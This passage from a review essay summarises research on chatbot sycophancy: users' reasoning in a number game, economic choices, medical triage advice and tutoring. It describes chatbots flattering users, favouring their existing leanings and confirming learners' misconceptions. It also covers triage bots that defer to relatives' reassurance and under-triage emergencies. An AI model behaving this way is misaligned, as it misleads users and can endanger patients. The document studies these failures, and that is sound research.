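An ordinary chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm the player's guess. Players who used it became slightly more confident, although 94% of them were wrong. Most players who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they learned that their first idea was wrong, and their confidence fell sharply. Sequences chosen to contradict the guess helped less than random ones, perhaps because a sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but still suggests that the numbers must rise. Of the players who used a fifth chatbot, which praised their thinking but had no instructions on choosing sequences, 11.8% found the rule, so flattery doesn't seem to explain the ordinary chatbot's poor result.

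More players dropped out when the sequences were random, possibly because the game was more frustrating. In that group, 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guesses. Even if the same share had also given no final guess, and all of them would have failed, the success rate with random sequences would still be about 25%.

The study had no group that played without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one makes people do worse than they would alone. In the original 1960 game, people chose their own sequences to test and overwhelmingly picked ones that fitted their guess, so someone playing alone might do no better than with the ordinary chatbot. The result is still clear evidence that chatbots could help people much more than they do now by showing them a fair sample.

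### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each of them 10 of 30 decisions that economists often study, most of them for real money. For example, participants divided $3 with a stranger, chose between savings and shares, estimated a tax bill, or decided whether to cooperate with a partner who might not. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after talking for about three minutes with an ordinary or more sycophantic version of GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Each participant experienced all three conditions on different tasks.

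The researchers listed 201 considerations that might come up, such as the tedium of a counting task or its good hourly pay, and had another model record which ones the chatbot mentioned. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if it supported the user's leaning. About 62% of the considerations it mentioned supported that leaning.

To measure the effect on choices, they took the average choice of people leaning towards a higher number, such as giving the stranger more, and subtracted the average choice of people leaning lower. Without a chatbot, this gap was 1.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary between people). If sycophancy pushed people further the way they were already leaning, the gap would grow. After talking with the ordinary chatbot, people leaning high chose 0.113 standard deviations lower than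 they would have otherwise, and people leaning low chose 0.103 higher:

**change in gap = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216**

The gap shrank by about a fifth. It shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in 10 of those the change was at least marginally significant. It grew by an at least marginally significant amount in only one task, in which people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks, one or two such results in each direction would be unsurprising even if the chatbot had no effect, so the coffee result may be due to chance. The change did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a right answer.

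The gap between the two groups may have shrunk partly because people chose more erratically. Three tasks had only two options, and if nearly everyone leaning towards an option chooses it, random switching brings the groups closer. When the researchers used people's certainty about which option was best instead of their choices in those tasks, the overall effect fell from about 0.21 to 0.13. Erratic choices can't explain all of the effect, though, because the ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer.

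Most of the tasks had no right answer, so the fact that participants' choices became more alike may not have been an improvement. A generous person who gives a stranger less after talking with a chatbot may have learned something about the odds or just drifted towards what most people do. Participants became more confident that they had chosen what was best for them, but Batista and Griffiths' players also became more confident while getting the rule wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that AI advice now tends to improve judgement, but their evidence supports this more strongly for estimating a tax bill than for deciding how much to give away.

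The more sycophantic chatbot took the user's side in 77% of the considerations it raised. It left the gap between users' choices only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chatbot, a difference that could easily be chance. More sycophancy therefore removed nearly all the narrowing that the ordinary chatbot produced, but it didn't push people further towards their leanings than deciding alone did. With the more sycophantic instructions, GPT-4o still brought choices closer together, but GPT-5.2 did not.

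The content of the conversations mattered more than their tone. The share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of how far choices moved, followed by agreement and then flattery. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding about one-sided facts. The researchers also found no sign that flattery makes people more receptive to opposing arguments.

### Users who discount flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people may expect chatbots to be sycophantic and correct for it. In their mathematical model, a chatbot has information about the best choice that the user lacks, but slants its advice towards the user's leaning. A user who knows the size of the slant can subtract it and recover the information.

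In a simplified example with invented numbers, two people are deciding how much of $100 to save. One leans towards $80 and the other towards $20, so they start $60 apart. The chatbot has information that points to $50, but the chatbot shifts its advice towards what each person wants to hear. Each person subtracts the shift they expect, then settles halfway between their own leaning and the corrected advice.

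| Chatbot's shift | Shift users expect | Final choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $65 and $35 | $30 |
| $15 | $15 | $65 and $35 | $30 |
| $15 | $0 | $72.50 and $27.50 | $45 |
| $30 | $15 | $72.50 and $27.50 | $45 |
| $45 | $0 | $87.50 and $12.50 | $75 |

In the model, users who correctly anticipate how much a chatbot slants its answers do as well as they would with an honest one. If the chatbot is more sycophantic than they expect, their choices converge less, as happened with the more sycophantic version in the experiment. The model also implies that choices should converge less among people who don't know about sycophancy. Consistent with this, choices in the experiment converged more among people who use AI at least weekly than among those who use it less.

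But the third row shows that choices can converge even if nobody discounts the chatbot's advice. The chatbot tells the first person $65, which is slanted but still below the $80 they had in mind. The gap grows only when the advice is more extreme than the user's own leaning, as in the last row. In the experiment, 38% of the ordinary chatbot's considerations were for the other side, which alone might have moderated people's choices. Frequent AI users' choices might also converge more because they may be better at getting useful information out of a chatbot.

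Other evidence suggests that many people don't notice the slant. Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted a reply less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but gave its endorsement no less weight. People could still discount flattery out of habit, without being able to describe it as bias. Researchers could test this by telling some users how often a chatbot sides with people and seeing whether those users give its agreement less weight.

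### How much agreement users want

If people prefer agreement, companies have a reason to supply it, both directly and through the preference training that shapes a model's replies. How strong that preference looks depends on which chatbots people are comparing:

| Study | More agreeable chatbot | Less agreeable chatbot | What users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsed the user | Condemned the user | The agreeable one |
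| Rathje and colleagues | Validated views | Challenged views | The agreeable one |
| Naveed and Fain | No instructions | Put accuracy first | The one with no instructions |
| Naveed and Fain | Strongly sycophantic | No instructions | No detectable difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic | Ordinary | The ordinary one, slightly |

People prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to one that argues. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people trusted the objective version less than the one given no instructions, even though the objective version was instructed to stay respectful and to change its position when given a good reason.

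Users' preference for agreement seems to level off at about the amount that ordinary chatbots already offer. Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic versions got no better ratings than the uninstructed one, though with only 200 people spread over four versions, the study could have missed a modest difference. Conlon and Schwardmann, who had far more data, found tiny differences against the more sycophantic chatbot. Participants rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, although that last result was only marginally significant.

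Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. On average, every model raised more considerations for the user's side than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and sycophancy had shown no significant trend since 2024. These messages concerned economic decisions, so models may behave differently when someone describes a family quarrel.

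Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces won't reduce sycophancy, and Conlon and Schwardmann argue that market forces aren't increasing it. Both can be right if users are happiest with roughly the current level, because a company then gains nothing by making its chatbot more sycophantic but risks worse ratings by making it challenge people more. OpenAI's GPT-4o update also shows that a company can make a chatbot too sycophantic without users asking for it.

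People might still turn to chatbots for the decisions where agreement does the most harm. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by asking participants whether they would rather use a chatbot for the current task or save it for a later one. Participants were more likely to want it for complex tasks and tasks with a right answer, and less likely to want it for moral ones. They didn't favour tasks where the chatbot made choices converge less. But these results show only how people ranked economists' tasks against each other. Outside the laboratory, nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked an AI for relationship advice, according to Cheng and colleagues.

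### How far the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from their different comparison groups. For their main result, Conlon and Schwardmann compare an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. Cheng and colleagues compare a supportive chatbot with a condemning one, and Batista and Griffiths compare an ordinary chatbot with a fair sample of examples. The choice of comparison matters even within Conlon and Schwardmann's data, where the gap between people with opposite leanings was 0.22 standard deviations smaller with the ordinary chatbot than with none, but about 0.18 larger with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one. Someone who saw only the second comparison would conclude that sycophancy drives people apart.

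The results are fairly close where the designs overlap most. Rathje and colleagues also compared a chatbot without special instructions with a control group, and it didn't significantly increase the extremity of political attitudes. The results differ most clearly for chatbots instructed to be sycophantic. Compared with no discussion of the topic, Rathje and colleagues' version made attitudes more extreme, while Conlon and Schwardmann's had no detectable effect on the gap between choices. The instructions may have differed in strength, since Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophantic chatbot still gave almost a quarter of its considerations to the other side. A shift of two or three points on an attitude scale is also small enough that it could easily go undetected in a different task.

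The studies also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues, and Rathje and colleagues, mainly measured judgements, attitudes and intentions, while most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks involved real money. But the evidence doesn't clearly show that agreement changes only what people say and not what they choose. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked how confident people were that their initial leaning was right, and found no sign that the ordinary chatbot pushed the confidence of people with opposite leanings further apart.

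The type of task probably explains more. When someone estimates a tax bill, the chatbot can work out the answer from the tax tables, and people's choices on such tasks moved closer together when it mentioned a number near the right one. In the number game, the chatbot supplied only examples, so a biased selection could make all of its help misleading. In a quarrel, nearly all the facts come from the user, who may leave out the other person's side. The chatbot then has little information to correct the user with, and may add little beyond its endorsement. Conlon and Schwardmann's moral tasks don't settle this, because dividing money with an anonymous stranger involves no shared history and little need to defend one's own behaviour.

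None of the four programmes tested this explanation directly. Researchers could repeat Cheng and colleagues' live chats with an ordinary chatbot and add a group that only reflects on the conflict. This would show whether ordinary agreement makes people less willing to apologise than they would be on their own. If the researchers also gave some of the chatbots the other person's account of the conflict, they could see whether better information counteracts the agreement.

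## Medical triage and health advice

A chatbot can't examine someone who asks about a symptom, so it relies almost entirely on what they report. From that, it has to judge how urgently they need care, which doctors call triage. The person then has to understand the advice and decide whether to follow it. The most dangerous mistake is under-triage, which means recommending less urgent care than the case needs. Over-triage means recommending more urgent care than the case needs, which wastes patients' time and money and crowds emergency departments.

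### From a right answer to a wrong decision

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what medical care to seek. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios to treat as their own, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a level of care on a five-point scale, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted health website.

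| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Chatbot users chose the right level of care about as often as the control group did, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Part of the problem was that people didn't tell the models enough. The models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases during the conversations, compared with 95% when given the full scenario. The researchers read 30 transcripts, and in 16 of them the user's opening message gave only some of the important facts. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. One user whose scenario described gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

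People also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. Relevant conditions came up in about 69% of conversations but in fewer than 35% of final answers, so at least about half of the people who had seen a relevant condition left it out. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were right. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 39% were right, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

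The chatbots might have helped people choose if they had hedged mainly on their wrong suggestions. The trial can't show this, because the researchers did not vary the chatbots' manner. It provides only anecdotal evidence about manner. One participant justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The scoring may explain some of the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. People named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to match.

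Two people described symptoms of the same dangerous bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. The model told the first person to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but the model had some reason to answer differently. Its mistake was to reassure the first person without asking how the headache had started.

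Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models may be more knowledgeable and better at questioning users. But testing a new model without real people could be misleading. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patients, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did. The simulated results also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. Users' opinions were a poor guide too, because people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they had made no better decisions.

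### Chatbots that ask questions first

A doctor would usually ask about symptoms a patient hasn't mentioned. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot at Google to do the same, described in *Towards Better Health Conversations*. In early interviews, eight of ten people preferred a version that first asked questions for several turns over one that answered immediately. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor, and that he was more confident because it asked for more information before answering.

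The questions also had to be easy to notice. In the next round of interviews, the chatbot scattered questions through long answers, and only one person in ten answered the questions directly. Another participant took them for rhetorical questions to think about. So the researchers moved the answer to a separate column and left the questions in the main conversation.

Next, 130 Americans each discussed a health question of their own with both this chatbot and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The new chatbot asked a specific question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. Users also told the new chatbot more. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 5.0 turns with it and 3.3 with the ordinary one, and users spent many of those 5.0 turns answering its questions.

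Participants found the new chatbot more helpful and better suited to their situation, although the two chatbots had different screen layouts, which may account for some of the difference. They had no clear preference for which one to use in future. They did not have to make a medical decision, and the researchers told them not to act on the answers. The study therefore shows that people will answer a chatbot's questions, but not that they get better advice as a result. Questions can also make a chatbot seem thorough, which could increase people's trust even if its answers are no more accurate, as longer explanations did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

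### Relatives who play symptoms down

Patients often report other people's opinions along with their symptoms. Someone with chest pain might add that their husband thinks it's indigestion. A chatbot that gives that opinion too much weight may recommend less urgent care than it otherwise would.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the triage advice of ChatGPT Health, a health service within ChatGPT. They ran the test in January 2026, days after OpenAI launched the service. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added details such as test results. They sent each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variations, changing the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms.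 ChatGPT Health had to answer each of the 960 messages with one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

Three doctors had decided what the right answers were. Half the vignettes had one right answer. The other half were borderline, and the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of care. With a suspected blood clot in the leg, for example, a patient could reasonably go to the emergency department or see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Reassurance from relatives had a clear effect only in the borderline cases:

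| Outcome | No reassurance | Relatives played symptoms down |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline cases: recommendation changed | 8 of 240 (3.3%) | 32 of 240 (13.3%) |
| Urgent cases with one right answer: under-triage | 20 of 112 (17.9%) | 15 of 112 (13.4%) |

The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. In the borderline cases, reassurance made a change four times as likely. The raw odds of a change were 32 to 208 with reassurance and 8 to 232 without, a ratio of about 4.5. The published odds ratio is higher, at 11.7, because it estimates the effect within a single case, and some cases were much easier to shift than others.

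The changes also went in both directions. Ramaswamy and colleagues told their peer reviewers that 21 of the 40 changed recommendations were for less urgent care. Eight of the 40 changed without any reassurance, so between 13 and 21 of the 32 changes with reassurance were towards less urgent care. Only 3 of the 480 answers in borderline cases recommended less care than the doctors considered safe.

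This is therefore modest evidence of harmful deference. A relative's opinion can also be useful, because someone in the room may have noticed that the patient is eating normally or has had the same pain before. A good triage nurse would ask what the relative had seen. ChatGPT Health couldn't do that here, because the instructions told it to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions.

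### What the emergency figure rests on

The study drew more attention for a different result. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, said that ChatGPT Health had under-triaged more than half of the cases that doctors judged to be emergencies. The figure was 33 of 64 answers, or 51.6%. All 64 came from four vignettes about two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

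In one asthma vignette, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and test results suggested that their breathing was starting to fail. ChatGPT Health often identified warning signs like these but gave them too little weight and made them sound less worrying. It told several patients that their ability to speak in full sentences was "reassuring" and advised them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

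The researchers later tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Counting these, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 emergency answers, or 17%. OpenAI may have updated the model between the two tests, but the calculation shows how much the headline figure depends on which emergencies the researchers chose. One peer reviewer also pointed out that the 960 answers weren't 960 independent tests, because changing the patient's race, gender or circumstances mostly made little difference.

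ChatGPT Health was more often too cautious than not cautious enough. It recommended a doctor or hospital in 65% of answers to patients who could safely have stayed at home, including 13 of 32 answers about a viral sore throat. Giving it test results for patients who could stay at home reduced over-triage from 95% to 34%, but most people who ask a chatbot about a sore throat don't have test results.

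Pulse, a British publication for health professionals, reported OpenAI's response that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested a version of this objection. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also rewrote each vignette the way a patient might put it, and let the models answer either in ordinary prose or with a letter. On the four emergency vignettes, the models' under-triage rate varied widely:

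| Wording of the question | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Prose | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Letter only | 20.8% |

Prose answers looked worse mainly because two AI judges had to convert each one to a letter. A typical reply to the diabetic patient without test results advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges scored only the main recommendation, so they counted this as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Every prose answer they marked as under-triage was in this 24-to-48-hour category. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the prose answers to patient-style messages gave advice that depended on something the patient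 had not yet checked or reported.

That kind of answer could be safe if the patient has a glucose meter and follows the instructions, but it might leave a frightened person unsure whether to go to hospital. The replication can't show which would happen, because no patient read the answers. In a small check, a doctor on the research team rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. The doctor also doubted that the emergency department was the only acceptable choice for the asthma patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues had used clinical guidelines to decide that it was, so some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement between doctors.

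Prose answers sometimes score better than letter answers. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma scenario, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 letter answers and all 25 prose answers. They first concluded that natural conversation makes models safer, but withdrew that general claim after the larger replication. Their results show that 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. Because the team did not test ChatGPT Health itself, the results don't show that its answers were safe.

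### Deference in the replication

The main replication hardly bears on the finding about relatives, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues left out the messages in which relatives played symptoms down. A smaller part of their work did include them. They sent two models all 16 versions of the asthma and diabetes vignettes without test results:

| Model and case | Emergency care, no reassurance | Emergency care, with reassurance |
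|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, asthma | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2, diabetes | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, asthma | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, diabetes | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Claude Opus 4.6 went from always sending the diabetic patient to the emergency department to almost never doing so. This is more worrying than Ramaswamy and colleagues' own result because the doctors had accepted only one answer in this case, but it is just one model's response to one case. The reassurance had no effect on GPT-5.2, so this kind of pressure does not sway every model. Guo, Yan and colleagues similarly found that claimed authority affected some models' medical answers much more than others'.

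One possible fix for such problems is to tell the model to think like a triage nurse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried an instruction of this kind, telling models to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient needed care. With it, GPT-5.3 Instant chose an acceptable level of care in 90% of the 60 cases, its best result in any format. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 67%, compared with 82% when it answered the same messages with a letter and no such instruction. The researchers ran this test only once, but it suggests that an instruction that makes one model safer could make another worse.

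### Tentative wording that still reassures

The confidence figures ChatGPT Health gave would have been little help to patients deciding whether they needed a second opinion. They averaged 79% when its recommendation was right and 76% when it was wrong, and for any given vignette, a more confident recommendation was no more likely to be right.

Most people will see words instead of percentages. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn or a child's fever. Some answers used confident wording and others tentative wording, and five of the 15 were wrong. Participants rated how confident each answer sounded and whether they would follow it, on seven-point scales. Averaging the published ratings by type of answer gives:

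| Type of answer | Sounded confident | Would follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Right, confident wording (5 answers) | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Right, tentative wording (5 answers) | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Wrong, confident wording (3 answers) | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Wrong, tentative wording (2 answers) | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Tentative wording barely affected how confident an answer sounded. Whether the answer was right had a much larger effect, perhaps because people rated advice as sounding less confident when they disagreed with it. People were also more willing to follow tentatively worded wrong answers than confidently worded ones. Few people believed the confident advice to ignore heartburn because "heartburn is never dangerous", but 36% of participants thought a tentative answer attributing a headache with disturbed vision to "probably just eye strain or dehydration" was accurate.

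These comparisons can only suggest explanations. An AI wrote the answers, and the researchers labelled them right or wrong without having a clinician check them. They did not test beforehand whether the tentative answers sounded tentative. Each answer appeared in only one style, so the wrong answers with tentative wording may have been more believable because of their content. Everyone saw the answers in the same order and reported only what they would do. In Kim and colleagues' better-controlled experiment, adding "I'm not sure, but…" to a medical answer did make people less likely to agree with it.

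The eye-strain example suggests why a hedge might fail in triage. "Probably" expresses doubt about the diagnosis, but "just" tells the reader not to worry. Even an accurate "probably" can mislead someone who needs to know whether to go to hospital, because a small chance of a serious illness can be reason enough to go. Let *p* be the chance that the problem is an emergency, *L* the harm of staying home if it is one, and *c* the cost of going to hospital if it isn't. Going is the better choice when:

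**p > c / (c + L)**

If missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, a patient should go when the chance of an emergency is above about 2%. So if a chatbot is 95% sure that the cause is eye strain, and the other 5% consists of emergencies, the patient should still go. The chatbot could truthfully say that eye strain is the probable cause, but a safer answer would add that the patient should get checked today because the symptoms occasionally mean something dangerous.

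### Whether people follow the advice

Good advice helps only if people follow it. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, studied this with real users of Symptomate, a free symptom-checking website. Visitors could fill in a structured questionnaire or talk to a chatbot. Both used the same program to work out likely conditions and the right level of care, so the main difference was how they asked questions and presented the advice. Infermedica makes both tools and employs the authors.

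The researchers analysed 116,890 completed sessions from January to August 2025. Afterwards, some users said in a voluntary survey whether they intended to follow the recommendation:

| Recommended care | Would follow the chatbot | Would follow the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Routine appointment | 28.5% | 32.3% |
| Appointment within 24 hours | 30.6% | 33.1% |
| Emergency department | 23.7% | 10.5% |
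| Ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |

The chatbot's users were more willing than the questionnaire's users to follow advice to stay at home or go to the emergency department, but not advice to make an appointment. This may be because a conversation can explain why a problem is harmless or urgent. However, the difference could also come from who answered the survey. Users had chosen their own tool. Of those who started with the chatbot, 54% finished, and 31% of those who finished answered the survey, which is about 17% of everyone who started. For the questionnaire, 73% finished and 6% of those who finished answered, which is about 4% of everyone who started. The chatbot's respondents may have been unusually patient people who already liked it.

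Even if the comparison is fair, nearly nine in ten respondents whom the chatbot advised to call an ambulance did not intend to do so. Some may have been trying out the site with invented symptoms. Others may have been right to ignore the advice, since no doctor reviewed the recommendations. Although the two tools shared a program, they may have worked from different facts, because a language model translated the chatbot conversations into standard medical terms. In the company's preliminary check, 73% of the terms the model extracted were correct.

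The chatbot's users were also much more likely than people who filled in the questionnaire to report a stressful situation (13.3% compared with 1.0%). The chatbot had a friendlier format, but it also asked everyone an open question about recent changes in their life, which the questionnaire did not. The researchers think this question probably explains the difference. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with a health chatbot, empathetic wording had no detectable effect on how much people disclosed, so asking a direct question may be the more reliable way to learn about a patient's life.

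Some evidence covers what patients do after triage advice, rather than what they say they will do. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes a study from the COVID-19 pandemic in which 53% of patients whom a triage tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. In another study, 60% of users who received overly cautious advice intended to follow it. None of the reviewed studies reported serious harm due to AI triage, but their under-triage rates ranged from 2% to 17%, partly because they defined under-triage differently. These figures don't show how much a tool's manner affected patients' decisions.

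Ranji argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the decisive test for diagnostic chatbots will be their performance in real triage, where human clinicians still do better. Newer models have at least reduced the risk in tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. In high-risk cases, the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%.

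With these error rates, a more persuasive chatbot could also do harm. If the difference Marecka and colleagues found for self-care also held for wrong advice, about 85 of every 100 people wrongly told to look after themselves would intend to do so after a conversation, compared with 62 after a questionnaire.

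## Tutoring and learning

A good tutor leaves students able to do the work without help. A chatbot can fail at this even if students hand in perfect homework with its help, so the most informative studies test students again after taking the chatbot away.

### Why learners are vulnerable

Learners often come to a chatbot with misconceptions, and they can't easily check what it tells them because they don't know the subject well enough to reliably spot a bad explanation. *SafeTutors* (2026), a set of tests for AI tutors, gives the example of a student who is solving 3x + 5 = 20 and asks whether x is 2. A good tutor would tell the student to put 2 into the equation, which gives 11 instead of 20. If the tutor just gives the right answer, 5, the student doesn't get to practise checking.

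Students can also mistake clear, complete help for their own understanding. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), high-school students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot then did worse on an exam than students who had practised without one, but they didn't think they had done worse or learned less. In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026), people rated AI feedback above educators' feedback for clarity, motivation and satisfaction, although they learned about the same amount from both.

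### Corrective friction

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, argue that good tutoring needs corrective friction, which is supportive feedback that openly identifies and repairs a learner's mistake. Suppose a biology student thinks cells need oxygen only for breathing. The tutor can say this is a common confusion, but must then explain that cells use oxygen to get energy from food. Kasneci and Kasneci worry that preference training, which tends to reward agreement, makes chatbots skip the correction.

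Blunt correction can backfire, though. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that strong correction makes some learners less engaged or persistent, and that feedback sometimes makes performance worse. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) cite research showing that students using educational software often abandon an assignment after a mistake.

According to *The Future of Feedback* (2026), the evidence on whether praise helps learners is mixed, and learners may find it less authentic when it comes from an AI. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that emotional language in AI feedback affects students' feelings more consistently than their behavior or learning. Long replies with praise and emojis can improve students' experience, but students may be less likely to read them to the end.

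Kasneci and Kasneci therefore object to a tutor endorsing or blurring a misconception it should correct when a student pushes for agreement, but not to warmth, tact or hedging. This seems a sensible distinction, because it lets a tutor suit its tone to the student without changing the facts.

### Debugging with an agreeable chatbot

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a chatbot goes along with learners' mistakes. The researchers gave each of 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two programs to improve, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. They had planted four mistakes in each program, such as training data with ten times as many examples of one group as of the other. Each student spent 10 to 15 minutes on each program, using an agreeable chatbot for one and a more corrective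 chatbot for the other.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before either replied, another model with access to the solutions listed the misconceptions in the student's message. The agreeable chatbot was told to be sycophantic, while the corrective one had no such instruction, and the list was enough to make it correct most misconceptions without being asked. When a question contained no misconception, the two chatbots were about equally accurate.

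| Outcome | Agreeable chatbot | Corrective chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Share of work spent in overreliance | 47% | 3% |
| Confidence in wrong beliefs | No significant change | Fell significantly |

The first row shows each student's improvement relative to the improvement from fixing all four mistakes. With the agreeable chatbot, the average improvement was statistically indistinguishable from zero. One student asked it a question based on a misconception, received irrelevant code, and spent several turns trying to get it to run. The student said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

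The difference in overreliance is partly due to how it was measured. Bo and colleagues counted a stretch of work as overreliance only if the chatbot had confirmed a misconception, so a chatbot that rarely confirmed misconceptions could hardly score high. The improvement in the programs is the stronger result because it doesn't have this problem.

The researchers measured beliefs by asking students before and after each task how sure they were that each of 12 statements was true or false. The corrective chatbot weakened students' misconceptions. The agreeable one mostly left them in place, much as the ordinary chatbot in Batista and Griffiths' number game left most players with the wrong rule. There is no clear evidence that the agreeable chatbot strengthened the misconceptions. It did less harm to the beliefs of students who used AI often, but this difference is tentative because the study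 had so few students.

Students rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. Bo and colleagues report that 17 of the 24 students (71%) did not detect the sycophancy. Of these, 12 noticed no difference between the chatbots, and five noticed one unrelated to agreement, such as formatting or depth of explanation. Some students thought the agreeable chatbot's help was poor because they had asked it bad questions. But students did feel that the corrective chatbot had offered more alternatives and that their program had improved more with it.

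Correction didn't always work either. One student doubted that a model with only six inputs could be "overfitting", which means learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. The corrective chatbot said directly that the model was overfitting. The student ignored the correction and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because of it.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary sycophancy, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge. The corrective chatbot never saw the full solutions, but it had a list of misconceptions that could hint at them, which most chatbots don't have. The researchers also encouraged students to state their own theories, because in pilot tests the two chatbots behaved much alike when students just asked what was wrong. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only 24 students, all from one university. No group worked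 without a chatbot, so the study can't show whether the agreeable one was worse than no help.

### Users' mistakes in the chatbot's advice

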